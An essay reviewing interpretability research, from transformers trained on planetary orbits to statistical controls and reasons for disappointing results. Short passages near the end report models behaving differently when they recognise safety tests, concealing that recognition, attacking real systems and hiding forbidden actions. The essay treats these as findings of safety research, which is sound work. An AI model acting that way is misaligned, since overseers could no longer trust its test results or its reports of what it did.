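Biologists often can't tell whether a network has missed something, because they don't know what there is to find. Researchers could tell with orbits, because the physics is already known. Johannes Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides.

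In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learned to predict planets' positions would also learn the law that governs their motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

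The researchers then gave the network related tasks with little data and looked at how it filled the gaps. A student who has understood gravity should need only a few examples to work out the force on a planet elsewhere in its orbit. They gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its estimates of the rest were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. Newton's law is

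force ∝ (mass of planet × mass of sun) ÷ distance²

For one sample of solar systems, the program returned a formula in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × one of the masses)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all nonsense. The same program found Newton's law every time when Vafa and colleagues applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the fault wasn't in the program.

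Networks trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that didn't change which next moves were legal. It had apparently learned little about the board beyond what it needed to choose the next move.

These tests show what a network uses when it learns a new task. A law could conceivably be present in the activations without affecting those tasks, so the results don't rule out that the network contains one.

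### Kepler or Newton, depending on memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside the same network and found a simpler problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, linear probes recovered only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents positions this poorly can't compute distances well enough to learn a law that depends on them.

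Liu and colleagues therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to handle such errors. It then predicted better than networks that used bins, but it still hadn't learned Newton's approach.

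The final change was to the network's memory. Newton's laws need only the last two positions to predict the next one:

next position ≈ current position + (current position − previous position) + acceleration × (time step)²

The middle term continues the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends its path towards the sun. Liu and colleagues varied how many earlier positions the transformer could see. With two, the network became more like Newton's account of orbits, which is based on force. A linear probe recovered 99.9% of the variation in the force, but only about 90% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse. With 100, the network became more like Kepler's account, which is based on ellipses, and the probe recovered about 90% for the force and 99.8% for the ellipse.

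This answers the suggestion that transformers can't represent the force. But the ellipse-fitting network made better predictions, because it used 100 positions rather than two and so averaged out more noise. Rewarding prediction alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues knew from Newton's laws that two positions would be enough. They also used a simpler set of orbits than Vafa and colleagues, and their evidence comes from probes, which don't show that a network uses the information they find. They point out that researchers can only probe for force if someone has already thought of it. They would like a second program to search the latent space for simple relationships by itself, but they consider extracting laws from general-purpose networks an unsolved problem.

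### Teaching people or building readable models

Even a correct law might be no use to physicists if they couldn't understand it. Mario Krenn, who researches AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, probably soon. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because he thinks the whole point of physics is to understand things from first principles. But Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins, also reports that he hopes new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, will break such solutions into pieces that people can manage.

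Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, puts more hope in teaching. She borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a *zone of proximal development*, the things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. On this view, researchers should look for the parts of a network's knowledge that are just beyond what experts know, then find exercises that teach the experts those parts. The grandmasters were a favourable case because they were extremely good at learning from examples.

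It is harder to see how this would work in science. Newsroom America reports that most scientific questions have no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and that scientists would hardly be satisfied with a method they couldn't explain to their colleagues. A chess player can win with an idea that is hard to put into words, but a physicist who proposes a law needs other physicists to be able to check it. Kim accepts that success isn't guaranteed. She is motivated partly by wanting her young children to be able to become experts in something and enjoy understanding it deeply.

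Other researchers avoid the problem by building models that people can read from the start. Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from data on orbits by building Newton's laws of motion into a network's design. Psychologists similarly gave networks the form of an existing theory of choice and let the networks learn only the missing parts.

King, who has spent decades automating science, wants to combine neural networks with logic and formal records of what is known. His robot Adam did research on yeast genes in the 2000s. It stated its background knowledge and rival hypotheses in logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Any hypothesis it confirmed was already a statement about genes, so people could read it. King credits Adam with being the first machine to find new scientific knowledge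 on its own in this way. He argues that a network that only predicts, however accurately, is not doing science.

But a readable model can only express ideas in the vocabulary its designers gave it. Adam could confirm a new claim about a gene, but it couldn't have come up with the idea of a gene. King thinks the problem of how a machine could invent concepts its designers didn't specify is still unsolved. AlphaZero's chess suggests that large networks may already be doing this, but so far people have had trouble saying what the concepts are.

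## Have the results been disappointing, and why?

Some of the strongest criticism of this research comes from people who do it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team write that ambitious work in the field, including their own, has made disappointing progress. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. He once hoped to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking, but he no longer sees how.

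That was a very high hope, and Nanda's team says that less complete work has still taught them a lot. For example, while studying why language models make things up, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across sparse autoencoder features that seem to track whether a model has any information about a given person or thing. By changing these features, they could make a model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

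Cognitive scientists and information theorists hoped to learn about minds, language and information, which doesn't require a complete account of any network. By that standard, looking inside networks has produced few results: a rule for how animals may revise their preferences, a possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease and some chess ideas that nobody can yet put into words. Other advances, such as epiplexity and Peterson and colleagues' findings about gambling, depended little on looking inside networks.

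Some researchers are optimistic. Cammarata thinks researchers gave up on neurons too early, and Simon and colleagues expect a theory of training. But the complaint that results have been disappointing is fair enough to need explaining, and the explanation may differ between the two hopes.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes. If a researcher tests 10,000 of them and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about 500 will look significant even when there is nothing to find. Statisticians knew how to correct for this, but the analysis didn't include the correction.

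Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, giving it random weights and feeding it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. They list similar results for other methods, including sparse autoencoders and maps of which pixels affect an image network's output.

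Correcting for the number of tests gets rid of the stray correlations, but it doesn't deal with the probe. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "wonderful" and "awful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn from the labels which is which. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare the trained network with many random ones:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

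If three of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. This test was tried on three kinds of probe, using 100 randomised networks each time.

| What the probe predicts | Layers that beat the randomised networks |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | None |
| A word's part of speech | The middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | The last layers |

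The third test kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The probe could predict about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates from the word vectors alone. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38%, and adding trained layers raised it only slightly. Most of the model's "map of the world" was therefore already in its word vectors. This weakens the claim that the later layers compute where places are, but not the claim that text contains the information.

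The film-review result is less conclusive than it looks. It came from only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, so a larger test might detect a difference.

False alarms can't be the whole explanation, because they produce too many discoveries and the complaint is that there are too few. They may explain why people expected so much, and inflated similarity scores probably raised expectations too. But some of the best findings have passed tests like these. The fractal that Shai and colleagues found collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs, and the modular-addition network got worse when Nanda's team removed the frequencies it used. The tests also take little computing. Twenty random networks are enough to get a *p* just below 0.05, and some of the other checks that Méloux and colleagues recommend take no more computing than running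 the network once.

### Easy features hide hard ones

A method can also find something real and miss something more important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that answers two unrelated yes-or-no questions about a string of zeros and ones. One is easy, such as whether a particular digit is a 1, and the other is hard, such as whether a group of digits contains an odd number of 1s. The network answered both perfectly on new strings. In the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations, and the answer to the hard one for about 5%.

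Researchers often start with the features that vary most, so they would notice the easy feature and might well overlook the hard one. Comparisons between networks have the same problem. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question and very different from one trained only on the hard question. Networks trained only on the hard question didn't even look much like each other.

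One cause is that networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Another cause is that there may be several ways to compute a hard feature. For example, to tell whether exactly one of two digits is a 1, one network might use units for "only the first digit is 1" and "only the second digit is 1". A different network could use units for "at least one is 1" and "both are 1".

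| Digits | Right answer | Units in one network | Units in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | No | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both networks keep the information needed to answer. But one no longer distinguishes 00 from 11, and the other no longer distinguishes 01 from 10, so neither network's activations can be converted into the other's.

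The same may be true of brains. Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, treat that as the best a model could do, and count the rest as noise. Some of that "noise" could be the same computation in a different format. Easy features might also explain why vision networks with very different designs predict brain activity about equally well, since any of them would learn those features.

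Language models raise a similar problem. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate between researchers, discusses the common practice of scoring an explanation by substituting it for part of a model and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. Most of that performance comes from easy tasks such as basic syntax. By one sceptic's rough estimate, an explanation could capture 98% of GPT-4's advantage over simple word statistics and still predict text no better than the older GPT-3.5. It might then miss everything that distinguishes GPT-4 from earlier models. The best example given explained 77% of the effect of one component of GPT-2, a far smaller model, and 30–40% when the researchers made the explanation more specific. A defender replied that an explanation can be useful without being complete, and that some of the lost performance may come from clumsy replacements.

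Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme example of how poorly activations can reflect computation. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version that works only for multiplication encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33. This turns 2 into 8 and 4 into 31. Multiplying 8 by 31 gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17, the encrypted form of 8. The computer has multiplied 2 by 4, but anyone looking inside it would have seen only 8, 31 and 17. Full versions can do any calculation this way.

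The encryption example shows only that a system can compute in an orderly way without having readable representations. It doesn't imply that networks encrypt their activations. The method is very slow, and Lampinen and colleagues think that practical limits like this may push networks towards simpler formats. The easy features that researchers find do affect what networks do, so finding them is still progress. Interventions can confirm these effects, but they don't reveal what researchers have missed, because researchers usually choose what to change with the same biased tools. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible. Anyone who did so for the small network would see that the easy feature couldn't account for the answers to the hard question.

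Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks. Lampinen and colleagues cite similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data, but nobody knows how much of what a language model does is hidden in this way.

### More than one explanation fits

Researchers can sometimes see everything in a network and still not know which explanation of it is right. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher switches off B, sees that the network still works, and concludes that A produces the output. Another switches off A and concludes that B produces it. The two explanations are equally simple, so researchers can't settle the question by choosing the simpler one.

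A different experiment shows that both units contribute. If you turn A on when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which shouldn't happen if only B affects the output. Turning B on likewise rules out the possibility that only A affects it.

Removing part of a large network may also have no visible effect because other parts compensate. Nanda's team gives this *self-repair* as one reason why a complete account still seems unattainable. In earlier work, Méloux and co-authors studied toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even among the simplest ones that fitted. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. Méloux and colleagues argue that most explanations of networks aren't identifiable from the evidence researchers usually collect, and that this is the deepest cause of the field's problems. They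 want researchers to report every explanation that passes their tests, instead of picking one.

The modular-addition network supports them. The account by Nanda's team did well in the team's own tests, but later researchers had to correct part of it.

But this problem is easier to reduce in networks than almost anywhere else. Further experiments can only shorten the list of surviving explanations, and researchers can run unlimited experiments on a network, while psychologists have far less access to their subjects. The differences between many of the rival explanations may not matter to psychologists anyway. The tiny network copies its input whether A or B carries the signal, so a theory of what it computes would be the same. The problem is serious when the rivals disagree about the algorithm, and researchers don't know in advance which experiments would separate them in a large network.

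### Looking for familiar concepts

Sparse autoencoders can pick up concepts that nobody thought to probe for, but someone still has to describe what they find. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discusses a neuron that is active on French text. The model has several such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same thing, so each probably has a more specific role that the label "French neuron" misses. Similar detail may have been lost when AI agents sorted the features of the protein model ESMC into familiar categories.

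testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests a test for the neuron descriptions that Cammarata and others rely on. A description should help to predict what a model will do better than simply reading the prompt would, even if the prompt is gibberish or contains a pattern that the model has never met. A familiar label that only fits familiar text would fail.

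A newer method uses a language model to write the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activations in ordinary sentences and a second copy to rebuild the pattern from that description. Both copies are rewarded more the closer the rebuilt pattern is to the original. With this method, they found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so.

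Nobody has to list the possible concepts beforehand, which helps with discovery. But the description has to be in words, so a concept that people lack might be described as the nearest one they have. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* also objects that the describing model can make things up, and that nobody can trace a description back to a particular part of the activations.

Language models have a more basic limitation as a source of new knowledge. People wrote most of their training text, so most of the ideas in it have already occurred to someone. Researchers could still discover something new in the models, because people follow patterns they have never noticed. English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus", though few could explain the rule. Linguists already know this rule, but there may be other patterns that show up only across millions of documents.

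### Too long to understand

Another possibility is that correct explanations exist but people can't understand them. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a theory as a short summary of a much larger set of observations. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used four variables to explain how a neuron fires. Sodium rushes into the cell, potassium flows out more slowly, and the combination produces a spike. A person can run through that in their head, which is why it feels like understanding. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it offers no comparable explanation.

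Méloux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, but inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for each word. Based on Qiu and colleagues' compression results of about one bit per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would shrink to a gigabyte, or roughly a thousand long novels in plain text.

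A shorter description might exist, though. Much of that gigabyte is likely to be separate facts, such as the capitals of countries, and you can understand how facts are organised without learning each one. Narrow questions can also have manageable answers, as the one about subject–verb agreement did.

The Transmitter supports its argument with the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits, which it compares to Ptolemy's astronomy. For about a thousand years, astronomers predicted the planets well by adding circles to circles. Newton's law hardly improved the predictions, but it replaced the circles with one short rule. The problem here is different from the one with AlphaFold, because the true account of orbits is short and the network's version was long. If networks often learn a patchwork where a simple law exists, even a perfect explanation of the network would only describe the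 patchwork. Liu and colleagues got closer to Newton's law by changing the network's training, which suggests that the patchwork isn't inevitable.

### What the laboratories wanted

People may also have found few new facts about language and minds because few were looking for them. Much of the work on large language models happens at the companies that build them, and those companies have other urgent problems to solve.

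Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year the team has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team has to find out why. The team had also found it difficult to explain networks completely. Tools that translate activations into text are doing better, and Anthropic already uses them for monitoring, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

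Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. It wants results within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. One study it treats as an example of this kind of work is Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them. When the researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing only two prompts, and understood very little else about what the model was doing.

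This work is useful, but it reveals little about minds. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that such research has to compete with methods that ignore a model's insides and need fewer resources, so projects survive by outperforming those methods, whether or not they explain anything. Nanda's team also demands stronger justification for studying toy networks and very small language models, because the results may not apply to leading models. Yet the most complete explanations so far, of modular addition and belief states, came from toy networks.

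The team has a good answer to part of this. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 results, it mostly worked on making the autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, so it learned little about whether they were a good way to understand a model. It learned far more by testing them on practical tasks. It also accepts a prediction that could turn out wrong as a suitable test, even if the prediction has no obvious use.

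Practical projects can also produce findings that interest psychologists. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason with the ordinary model it was built from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and go back over an earlier step. The ordinary model was fairly good at backtracking once it had started but bad at starting at the right time. When the reasoning model was used only to trigger backtracking in the ordinary one, the pair recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Psychologists could ask whether students who improve at mathematics also learn mostly when to check their work.

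The earlier disappointment was one of the reasons for the recent changes at Google DeepMind, so the changes can't have caused it. But safety was a central aim long before the changes. testingthewaters quotes an influential 2021 Anthropic paper in which the researchers hoped to explain current safety problems and anticipate new ones. They were trying to learn about networks, and any lessons for linguistics would have been a bonus.

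### A young field

Very few people worked on mechanistic interpretability until recently. Wiblin says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Reverse engineering*, an overview of one part of the field, estimates that 100 to 200 people work on that part full time.

The field as a whole is harder to call young, since Hinton was examining the weights of his family-tree network in 1986. But that network held facts about just 24 people, and networks that can write fluent English or predict the effects of DNA are only a few years old.

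The field's youth is a convenient excuse for disappointing results because it can be used indefinitely. It is more persuasive when researchers understand the same network better than they used to, as they sometimes do. For example, the clock and the pizza looked like different algorithms in 2023 but like versions of one algorithm two years later. Even with steady progress, though, the field could be falling behind, because the networks that people most want to understand keep changing. Nanda's team notes that current models write long chains of reasoning, use tools and act over many steps, which makes them harder to analyse.

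### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The tools find patterns where there are none | Many published findings disappear when researchers repeat them with randomised networks |
| Easy features hide hard ones | Explanations keep failing on the abilities that separate strong models from weak ones |
| Several explanations fit | Separate teams explain the same network differently, but agree more as they run more interventions |
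| People look for familiar concepts | New facts come mainly from networks that didn't learn from human text |
| The true account is too long | Researchers fully explain narrow abilities, even in large networks, but not open-ended ones |
| The effort went elsewhere | New facts start to appear when more people look for them |
| The field is young | Explanations of any given network improve from year to year |

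The best-supported reason for the failure to explain large networks is that a full explanation is too long. Every nearly complete explanation covers a tiny network or a narrow task, and better statistics wouldn't make hundreds of thousands of neurons easier to follow. Hidden features and rival explanations probably add to the difficulty, but researchers have studied both mostly in small networks, where they could check the answers.

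The shortage of new facts about the world seems to result more from what researchers studied and what they were looking for. The best candidates came from systems that had not learned from human writing: a chess program that had never seen a human game, a model of human DNA, and tiny networks trained on animals' choices. But there are only a few such cases, and failed attempts may have gone unpublished, so nobody can say how often a serious search succeeds.

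Familiar concepts and too little effort are hard to separate as explanations, because most of the attention has gone to language models and few of the people studying them have been looking for new facts about language. A group of linguists could test this by spending several years searching a language model for grammatical patterns that aren't in any textbook, then checking each one against how people speak. If they found new patterns, the main problem until now would have been too little searching, whereas finding only known grammar would make the limits of human text and human labels the likelier explanation.
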